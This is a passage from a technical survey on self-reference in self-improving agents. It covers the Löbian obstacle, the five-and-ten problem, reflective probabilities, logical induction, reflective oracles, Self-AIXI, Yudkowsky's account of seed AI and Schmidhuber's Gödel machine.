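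*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that in a formal model, simple forms of self-trust lead either to this procrastination paradox or to the Löbian obstacle, where the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each system in an infinite series proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Each system's theorems can't all be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but only of structures that also contain extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In the button example, the systems prove that someone presses the button on some day, but the number of that day is one of the extra ones.

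A weaker kind of trust avoids this for some goals. Suppose a successor proves that a certain program will never output an error. If the program does output one, say at step 5,000, the successor's system can prove that too, by tracing the program's steps up to that point, so the system is inconsistent. The agent can therefore believe the successor's claim if it trusts that the successor's system is consistent. Fallenstein proved in 2013 that there is an infinite series of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. This kind of trust can continue indefinitely along such a series, but it covers only claims that something never happens, and not, for example, a claim that a parcel will eventually arrive.

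Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a remedy of Fallenstein's called parametric polymorphism. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Its axiom of trust is that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a drone safe for the next κ steps, and building a successor takes one step. The successor will act only if it can prove that the drone will be safe for κ steps. From this the agent can infer only that the drone will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over, but the step spent building the successor brings the total to κ.

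The agent can therefore approve a successor with the same system and the same goal. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the trust is always one step weaker than the theorem requires. But the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, so the agent can't prove that the drone will be safe forever.

### Whether the obstacle rules out runaway improvement

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, draws a broader conclusion from a similar limit. His agents know only truths, and a computer could in principle list everything each agent knows. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows programs that list what the other knows and knows that the other is truthful. William Reinhardt had proved that no such agent can totally endorse itself. It can know its own code or its own truthfulness, but not both. This choice is awkward for an agent that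 rewrites itself, since it needs its code to make changes.

Alexander ranks agents by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. An agent's score is the first ordinal larger than all those it can identify from a program that describes them. If agent A totally endorses agent B, A can collect all the ordinals that B identifies and describe the next one, so A has a higher score. A descending series of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. From ω, for instance, any step down leads to a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps can follow. So there can't be an infinite series of agents in which each totally endorses the next.

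Alexander argues that a designer would normally know its creation's code and know that the creation's mathematical beliefs were true. If so, a machine could never design another with a higher score. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. He allows an exception if two designers each write half of the code and keep their halves secret from each other.

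The mathematics is sound, but it gives only weak support to this conclusion. Alexander's measure gives every agent unlimited time, so a successor that ran a million times faster would get the same score. Speed is a large part of what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. A designer might also give its successor a new axiom that the designer believes is probably true but doesn't know to be true. The designer then wouldn't totally endorse the successor, which could have a higher score. The theorem therefore limits how much a designer can know about a stronger successor without ruling out that it could build one.

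### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own code can also go wrong over a simple choice. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules. It works as follows:

- It searches through all proofs up to some very large length for a statement of the form "If I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars".
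- If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five.
- Otherwise, it takes the ten.

Let S be the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The second half looks plainly false, but the agent can prove S:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the search finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
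3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this, since it knows its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough. The agent hasn't proved anything false, and its system is consistent. Its mistake is to compare its options using "if" in the logician's sense, where an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A person choosing between the bills wants to know what *would* happen if she took the ten, and she can't learn that from the fact that she won't take it.

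One remedy is to add a rule, applied before the others, that makes the agent take a bill if it finds a proof that it won't. This protects the agent, though it looks perverse, like the contrarian program. Suppose the agent could prove S. The rules imply that taking the ten pays $10, so together with S they would give a short proof that the agent won't take the ten. The new rule would then make it take the ten, and its system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves S, as long as the agent searches slightly longer for proofs about its own choice than for proofs about the payoffs. The agent finds no reason to prefer the five, and takes the ten.

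The new rule prevents the agent from proving what it will choose before it chooses, so Spohn and Levi's slogan has a limited application here. An agent can still consider the alternatives when a prediction is only probable, but if it proved that it won't take an option, every claim about the result of taking that option would be trivially true. The rule works for this case, but it isn't a general account of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

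### What the obstacle blocks

People constantly rely on reasoning they haven't proved sound. A mathematician believes arithmetic is consistent because she understands what numbers are and because nobody has found a contradiction. An engineer trusts a new program after testing it. The obstacle applies specifically to proving, within a system, that everything the system proves is true. Even an agent that demands proofs can do a great deal without such a proof.

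The agent can accept its successor's conclusions one at a time by checking a proof of each. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the agent can benefit from a successor that is better at mathematics, although it can't approve all the successor's results in advance. The agent can also compare a new version of itself with the old one. If it proves that the new version makes the same decisions in half the time, it has shown that the new version is no worse than the old one, even if it can't prove that those decisions are right. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, also depends on such a comparison.

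Engineers already work within the same limit. In 2006, John Harrison set out to use HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify its own core. Gödel's theorem prevented him from proving the whole system sound from within. Instead, he used HOL Light to verify a version of itself without the axiom that infinitely many objects exist, then added a stronger axiom to HOL Light to verify the full version. The second proof gives no reassurance to anyone who doubts the stronger axiom, but both proofs help find programming errors.

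*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this approach to programs that modify themselves. A language model or a person may propose any change to a running system, but must supply a proof that the change meets a stated policy. A small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. The proposer need not be trustworthy, because a bad proof will fail. In Amin's example, the program being modified is an interpreter, which runs other programs, and the policy requires everything that worked before to give the same result. One change makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, multiply the three numbers to give 24. The checker accepts this change because the result of (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejects another change that would double every result.

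The checker can't establish its own soundness, so Amin keeps it small enough for people to examine. The system can also change the policy, but only if another checker one level up approves. This resembles the series of ever stronger systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, and Amin lists the theory of such repeated steps as an open question. Her policy guarantees that old programs still work, but doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

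People disagree about whether the obstacle matters for building a real AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a defender of the research concedes that its benefit is "neither obvious nor certain" and that whoever builds an AI may solve the problem as a side effect, but still thinks it is valuable to be able to state the difficulty precisely. In *New report* (2015), which announced *Vingean Reflection*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

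The best argument for demanding proofs is that small risks add up when an agent changes itself many times. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of making 1,000 changes without one is only about 37 per cent. Ordinary testing might not detect such rare faults. But the calculation assumes that the faults are independent and that nobody repairs them. An agent that can find and undo its mistakes needs less certainty about each change. Even a flawless proof that a program meets its specification doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification.

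Complete self-trust would also be a mistake for most bounded agents. Suppose an agent has independently reached 10,000 conclusions, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 22,000, so the agent should be almost certain that at least one is false. It needs to know how much to trust each conclusion. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their standards in their successors. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve them.

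## Approximate self-knowledge through probabilities

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern systems that either prove a sentence or don't. An agent that can be 50 per cent confident of a sentence can hold more accurate beliefs about itself. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities can describe itself to any chosen precision, though not exactly.

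### A probability assignment that describes itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), describing it as a loophole in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski proved in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for each language in a richer one, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. The second approach leaves both paradoxical sentences and many ordinary claims about the language undefined.

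Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that includes arithmetic. P is coherent if its values could come from giving weights to the possible situations that the sentences might describe, and adding up the weights of those in which a sentence is true. Now add to the language a symbol for P itself, so that "P(rain) > 0.6" is also a sentence and has a probability. The reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

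if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.6, for example, P assigns probability 1 to this value lying between 0.59 and 0.61, and also between 0.599999 and 0.600001. The principle doesn't require P to assign probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.6.

This small uncertainty disarms sentences like the liar. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5".

- If P(G) were 0.4, P would be certain that P(G) is below 0.5. It would therefore be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1.
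- If P(G) were 0.6, P would be certain that P(G) is above 0.5. It would therefore be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) is 0.5. P is then certain that P(G) is extremely close to 0.5, but only 50 per cent confident that it is below 0.5.

If P also assigned probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.5, it would have to assign probability 0 to G, and the contradiction would return. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out that an exact version of the principle fails for the same reason that a language can't contain its own truth predicate.

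An agent that can form sentences like G therefore can't have both coherent credences and exact knowledge of them. Christiano and his co-authors keep coherence and give up exactness. The philosopher Michael Caie has used such sentences to argue that a rational agent's credences may have to be incoherent. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* uses Saul Kripke's theory of truth to develop another option, in which the exact probabilities of some sentences remain unsettled. Giving up exactness seems the smallest loss, since a bounded agent could rarely use knowledge of its credences to the billionth decimal place.

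The proof shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. It matches each coherent assignment Q with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true claim of the form "Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b". Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, which means that it satisfies the reflection principle.

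*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by Yudkowsky, presents the result as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle. But an agent that has to choose actions or approve successors needs to reason about its own reliability in general, and the approach has a serious weakness here because P can't be certain that it satisfies the principle. The only coherent assignments that can be certain of this are ones that violate the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves the stronger result that if P satisfies the principle, it must give a probability of zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. The researchers had hoped that an agent could start with a little confidence in this claim and raise it by learning, but updating on evidence can't raise a probability from zero.

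The approach also fails to prevent the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later one to press. An agent whose choice depends on a sharp threshold may also be unable to predict that choice. If it acts only when P(G) is below 0.5, it can't determine whether it will act even from a description of P(G) accurate to a billion decimal places.

### A market in mathematical sentences

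*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gradually approaches this kind of self-knowledge. The paper addresses how an agent should assign probabilities to facts that it could work out but hasn't yet. A coherent agent has to be at least as confident of every theorem of arithmetic as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because every theorem follows from the axioms. A bounded agent can't meet that standard. Before it has calculated the millionth digit of π, it should probably be 10 per cent confident that the digit is a 7.

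Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the price at which traders can buy or sell that share. A theorem prover slowly outputs new results, and the traders look for mistakes in the prices. If φ costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and gain 10 cents whichever is true, without knowing what φ means.

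The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make it switch suddenly from buying to selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm. It gives each trader limited budgets, and gives less weight to traders later in its list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm's total gains never exceed $1. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices.

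Since arithmetic can describe programs, some of the shares are about the market's own prices. A trader could profit if these shares were persistently wrong, which is how a logical inductor comes to know its own probabilities. Suppose a program can efficiently produce a sentence φₙ for each day n, along with margins δₙ that shrink to zero, and suppose the bounds aₙ and bₙ can be worked out efficiently from the prices. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

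- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

For instance, let φₙ be "The nth digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method predicts the digits, the inductor's price for φₙ approaches 10 cents as n increases, and the inductor becomes almost certain that this price is between 9 and 11 cents.

The theorem covers patterns of questions in the long run and gives no guarantee about any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait for prices to become accurate. If a program could compute, for every provable sentence, when its price would stay within any given distance of $1, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable, and no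 program can do that.

A logical inductor handles liar-like sentences much as Christiano's assignment does. Suppose that, for each day n, χₙ is true if and only if its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy shares of χₙ, since each would be sure to pay $1, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. As n increases, the price approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 80 cents it will be on. If traders could switch abruptly from buying at any price below 80 cents to selling at 80 cents or above, no price would balance their orders.

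### Trusting one's later conclusions

A logical inductor also has reasonable expectations about its future probabilities. Let f(n) be some later day, which must be reasonably easy to compute. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n and the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero. If today the inductor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that tomorrow's price will be 90 cents and an 80 per cent chance that it will be 10 cents, today's price should be about 26 cents. The inductor won't go on pricing shares at 26 cents while expecting to price them at 50 tomorrow.

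This might be true of a stubborn agent that never expected to learn anything. The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it is that

Eₙ[φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p] ≳ p,

where the left side is how likely the inductor now thinks φₙ is, on the assumption that it will later give φₙ a probability above p. An inductor may now think that a conjecture is only 30 per cent likely. But if it supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident, it will now give the conjecture a conditional probability of at least about 95 per cent. Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true, and this kind of trust is a partial substitute.

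The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually between p and a slightly higher value. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs. The theorem would be false with a sharp condition. Suppose φₙ is true if and only if its later price is below 50 cents. If the inductor assumes that the price will be 50 cents or more, then φₙ is certainly false, and the inductor should disagree with its future self. If it assumes only that the price will be very close to 50 cents, it should give φₙ a probability of about 50 per cent.

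An inductor can also come to trust arithmetic without proving that arithmetic is consistent. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however quickly it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that there is no such proof of any length never approaches 1, because the theorem prover can't rule out the nonstandard numbers that appear in the procrastination paradox. Confidence about proofs of bounded length would be enough for many practical purposes, since no agent will ever read infinitely many proofs.

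The self-trust theorem applies to later outputs of the same algorithm, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to trust a successor that works differently. A logical inductor makes no decisions and can't direct its effort to the questions that matter most. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

### Oracles that may answer at random

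*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies agents that do make decisions. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Suppose such a program always outputs yes or no, and someone asks whether its probability of outputting yes is greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

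This freedom is enough to handle the contrarian program, C, which obtains a prediction of its own decision and does the opposite. Suppose C asks the oracle whether C approves a certain plan with probability greater than one half. C rejects the plan if the answer is yes and approves it if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that C approves with probability 1 − q.

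- If 1 − q is greater than one half, the oracle has to answer yes, so q is 1. But then 1 − q is 0.
- If 1 − q is less than one half, the oracle has to answer no, so q is 0. But then 1 − q is 1.
- If 1 − q is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. It answers yes half the time, so q is one half, as required.

The oracle is right about the probability that C will approve the plan, but it can't predict what C will do. Whenever it answers yes, C rejects the plan, and whenever it answers no, C approves it. If C instead asked whether that probability was greater than 0.8, the oracle would have to answer yes 20 per cent of the time, so C would approve the plan 80 per cent of the time. C's decision is unpredictable because the oracle tosses its coin only when C asks.

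Players in game theory also randomize to avoid being predictable. If a player chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, each with probability one third, an opponent who knows this can't use it to gain an advantage. Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to define agents that treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment, even when those agents are also reasoning about them.

These agents can still procrastinate. Suppose each day's agent presses the button unless the probability that a later agent will press it is 1. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that someone presses it on day i or later. If bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, so the agent on day i would press the button, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. Every bᵢ must therefore be 1, and each agent can leave the button alone. As *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* explains, the oracle's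 answers are consistent even if nobody ever presses the button. Each answer depends on the next day's answer, and there is no last day on which the oracle would have to be right.

### Universal agents and their self-models

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any computable environment. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter describes it as a standard that practical AI programs should aim at. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program q that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then follows the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

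Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(π, q),

where the sum runs over those programs and V(π, q) is the total future reward that π would earn if q were the environment. A program of 10 bits gets 1,024 times as much weight as one of 20 bits.

AIXI is not computable, so no computable environment can contain it. It can't consider the hypothesis that a machine in the room is running AIXI, even if that is true. Its hypotheses also treat its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so none of them describes what would happen if something in the environment changed how it chooses. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on each of its choices, even if the program never has to show that it has settled. They found a limit-computable agent whose choices are almost as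 good, but that agent isn't computable either, so it has the same difficulty modelling itself.

A Bayesian learner normally has to give the truth some initial probability in order to learn it, a condition called the grain of truth. Letting AIXI consider a wider class of environments usually doesn't meet this condition, because the best agent for the wider class is too complex to belong to any environment in that class.

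Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, this agent predicts its own behaviour instead of planning over every possible sequence of actions. With ten possible actions, there are ten billion sequences of ten actions, even before one considers what the environment might do. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies,

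ζ = Σ ω(π) × π,

where ω(π) is how likely it thinks it is to be following policy π. It estimates the value of each action on the assumption that it will then behave as ζ predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If it finds a better action than the one ζ predicted, it takes that action, and ζ learns from the change.

ζ is a self-model, but Self-AIXI doesn't need introspection to build it, since an outsider with the same record of its actions could calculate the same mixture. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's choices eventually become as good as AIXI's. This requires ζ to become an accurate predictor of what Self-AIXI does, so Self-AIXI's own policy has to be among those in the mixture.

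According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Cole Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that the proof relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes a version of the agent that, with a small probability τ, picks uniformly at random from all |A| possible actions, and otherwise takes its preferred action. With ten actions and τ at 0.05, it takes the preferred action 95.5 per cent of the time and each other action 0.5 per cent of the time. Some of the random choices are bad, but they keep the agent learning about actions it would otherwise never try, which lets the paper prove that the agent's choices eventually become nearly optimal.

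*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, uses reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes the best responses to its own members. An agent can therefore assign some probability to the truth about other agents like itself, and the same method works for Self-AIXI's model of its own policy. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which brings the construction slightly closer to what real computers can do. But all the players have to use the same oracle, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify. Real agents built by different companies would have no obvious way to agree on which random answers to expect.

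Self-AIXI's model of itself is separate from its model of the environment, so it can predict its own actions without considering that it is part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, calls such an agent "decoupled". The paper's embedded agents instead use a single model to predict both their observations and actions. Meulemans and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem with reflective oracles or with reflective universal inductors, a related framework of their own.

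The difference between decoupled and embedded agents matters when an agent meets others that reason as it does. Suppose two companies run copies of the delivery program. Both do better if both avoid a congested road than if both use it, but each does better by using it, whatever the other does. A decoupled program treats the other's choice as part of the environment, unaffected by its own, and uses the road. An embedded program may learn that the two copies usually choose alike. It then expects that if it avoids the road, its copy probably will too, so it may decide to avoid it. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. With a better self-model, the program can estimate more accurately how often the copies choose alike, but this doesn't settle the dispute.

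### What a bounded agent could take from these constructions

No real computer could run these agents, but a bounded agent could avoid some paradoxes by making its choices less abrupt. Suppose the delivery program announces the probability r that it will reject a plan, and a dispatcher uses this forecast to decide how much help to send the driver. The program then estimates that the plan will run 34 − 8r minutes late. If it rejects every plan that would be more than thirty minutes late, no forecast can be right, because any forecast below 0.5 makes it certain to reject the plan and any other forecast makes it certain to approve.

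Now suppose the chance of rejection rises steadily from 0 at 28 minutes to 1 at 32. A forecast of 0.5 gives an estimate of thirty minutes, at which the chance of rejection is 0.5, so the forecast is right. The program can find such a forecast by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and twenty halvings locate it to within one part in a million. Under this gradual rule, however, the program will sometimes approve a plan with an estimated delay of 31 minutes. When many forecasts depend on one another, finding consistent values for all of them may also take far too long.

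A bounded agent could also use a small version of the market, with simple monitors that each check its probabilities for one kind of mistake. One monitor might detect that the probabilities of approval and rejection don't add up to 1, and another that the program is overconfident. Neither would need any knowledge of traffic. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that their method will eventually lead to useful algorithms, as Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction led to methods that combine many predictors. But the method's guarantees are against every efficient trader and hold only in the limit, so they would not automatically apply to an agent with a few dozen monitors and limited time.

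A bounded agent could plan, as Self-AIXI does, with a learned model of its own habits. It would have to keep testing the model by occasionally departing from those habits. Because the model is learned from past behaviour, it would go out of date when the agent changed itself.

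## Self-models in the theory of self-improvement

An agent that is about to change itself can make only limited use of a model of its past behaviour, because it has to predict how a version that doesn't exist yet would behave. Theories of self-improvement differ on how an agent could make such predictions, and it may be able to improve without them.

### What a self-model does

Suppose the delivery program has records of how 10,000 approved plans turned out. On most days about 3 per cent of plans ran late, but on wet evenings 12 per cent did. The program reruns some of its wet-evening decisions with different inputs. It finds that it adds 7 minutes for rain and 10 for rush hour, but that the two together actually add about 25 minutes, not 17, because rain slows heavy traffic more than light traffic.

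The program evaluates adding another 8 minutes whenever it rains during rush hour. It runs a modified copy of itself on last year's plans and predicts that only 4 per cent of the plans it approves for wet evenings will run late. It then adopts the change. If 9 per cent run late, either the traffic has changed or the program's prediction of the change's effect was wrong.

To find the weakness, the program needed to know how reliable it was and what caused its estimates. To predict the change's effect, it needed to know how it would behave with different code. To check the result, it needed new evidence of its reliability, which had to come from the roads. A program can be bad at one of these steps and still improve. For example, careful checking can make up for poor predictions if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

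### When a model becomes a self-model

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky distinguishes four increasingly strong ways in which a model can bind to the thing it represents:

- A sensory binding exists when the contents of the model correspond to features of the thing. He warns that this correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind.
- A predictive binding exists when the model correctly predicts what will happen.
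- A decisive binding exists when the model predicts the effects of several possible actions well enough to choose the best.
- A manipulative binding exists when the system can start from a result it wants and invent a series of actions that leads to it.

The last two differ because a system can't always try every action. It might test twenty settings one by one, but there are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, and even a short piece of code has more than ten characters.

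Yudkowsky applies these grades to an imaginary AI called Aisa. If Aisa merely contains a symbol spelled "Aisa", the symbol means no more to it than "G0025" would. But if Aisa can detect when it uses a particular rule of thumb, and learns when it tends to use the rule and what usually follows, it can predict its own operation. If it also learns that giving one of its processes more computing power produces useful ideas in some situations, and gives the process more power in those situations, its model of itself has a manipulative binding. Yudkowsky thinks Aisa can then legitimately say "Aisa is using this rule".

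He requires something more before Aisa can say "I", because a program can know facts about itself without knowing that they are about itself, as Lenat's program Cyc could know about Cyc without knowing that it was Cyc. Aisa has to model itself differently from how it would model Aileen, an AI just like it. One such difference arises in planning. If a plan has three steps that are useless separately, Aisa should take the first only if it expects to take the other two. It can settle whether it will take them by deciding, whereas it could predict Aileen's later steps only by modelling Aileen.

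This account bases the use of "I" on control more than on introspection. It also suggests why self-modification is hard to plan. A rewritten Aisa would make its own decisions, perhaps by different methods, so the present Aisa can't simply decide what the new version will do. It has to predict the new version's behaviour, much as it would predict Aileen's.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky distinguishes a seed AI from what he calls weakly self-improving processes, in which a fixed improver works on a growing store of material. Human culture, for example, grew quickly because each discovery made others easier, but the brains making the discoveries stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the material also make the improver more intelligent.

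A program can modify its own code without improving much. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing, because each new version uses the same optimizations as the last. Yampolskiy doesn't count this as recursive self-improvement.

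What a system can improve depends partly on how well it understands itself. Yudkowsky describes four stages of this understanding:

1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the method the code carries out, as ordinary optimising software does.
2. It can change the method, because it has simple beliefs about what the code is for. It would know, for instance, what two different ways of storing a list have in common.
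3. It can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a relevant idea, to the particular methods responsible. It could then invent and test new methods.
4. It understands intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can trace the connection from that idea through its own thinking down to its source code, and can add processes that contribute to intelligence in new ways.

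He adds that an AI at the third or fourth stage might still invent nothing better than what its programmers had written. He has a separate four-stage scale for who does the work, and even at its last stage the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, with the programmers better at it. He expected programmers to give an early AI clear measures of success. He saw recursive self-improvement as a consequence of having a capable AI, not a shortcut to getting one.

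Yudkowsky later changed his mind about much of this paper, writing in a July 2006 email, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that many of his opinions had changed since 2002. He no longer thought that calling intelligence "complex" explained anything, and he no longer described the growth of culture as exponential. He still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but now claimed only that it should be possible to build some kinds of mind that improve themselves strongly.

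Yudkowsky was replying to Eric Baum, who saw no real difference between the two kinds. Baum suggested that the top level of an intelligent system could be simple and fixed, like an auctioneer who compares bids without knowing anything about the goods. Such a system might become just as intelligent by improving only the levels below. Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter which level improves, since an AI could apply all its intelligence to improving itself. To show that people lack this ability, he invited Baum to try to speed up his neurons from 200 hertz to 200 megahertz by thought alone.

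The example shows that an agent gains a lot from being able to change its lower levels, but it doesn't show that the agent must understand them. Baum's auctioneer could keep whichever change worked best without knowing why it worked.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the most exact account of a program that uses knowledge of itself to improve. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its whole state at any moment is a string of bits, s, which holds a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software, p. At first, p consists of an ordinary program for dealing with the environment, which may be quite poor, and a program that searches for proofs. The goal is to maximise the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life,

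u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where Env is the state of the environment, t is the present time, r(t) is the reward at that time, and T is when the machine's life ends.

The designer gives the proof searcher six kinds of axiom. They cover

- how the hardware changes s from one cycle to the next;
- the rewards for events and the costs of actions, including computation;
- what the designer knows about the environment;
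- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings;
- the initial contents of s, including p;
- the utility function u.

One hardware axiom might be that the number of the current instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. The software can contain a full description of itself for the same reason a quine can.

The machine then works as follows:

1. It runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs one line at a time. A technique can add an axiom, a line that follows from earlier lines, or a dated observation of what is in the machine's memory. It can't add anything else, so no invalid step gets into a proof.
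2. A technique can also write a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite.
3. The machine looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which is that, at some time t₁,

   u(run switchprog at t₁) > u(continue with p at t₁).

4. If it finds a proof before t₁, it waits until then and hands control to switchprog. This may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

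The machine can learn about itself by observing its memory as it runs, which is sometimes the quickest way to find out what a program will output. But it can't observe some values, such as the number of the current instruction, which changes while the machine is reading it. The machine may be able to work out such a value from its code, but Schmidhuber accepts that some values may be impossible to deduce.

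#### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The utility of continuing with p takes account of every rewrite that p might find later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 unit of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 1.1 but delete the proof searcher. If it would otherwise find a rewrite tomorrow that raises the reward to 1.5, switching now is worth 110 and waiting is worth 1 + 99 × 1.5 = 149.5. The target theorem is false, so the machine doesn't make the rewrite. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, the machine could still make the second one tomorrow. Switching now would then be worth 1.1 + 99 × 1.5 = 149.6, and the machine could accept it.

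The theorem assumes that the designer can state the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency seems too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom gave the wrong speed for a memory chip, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial. The guarantee therefore requires the designer to describe the hardware and environment correctly at the start.

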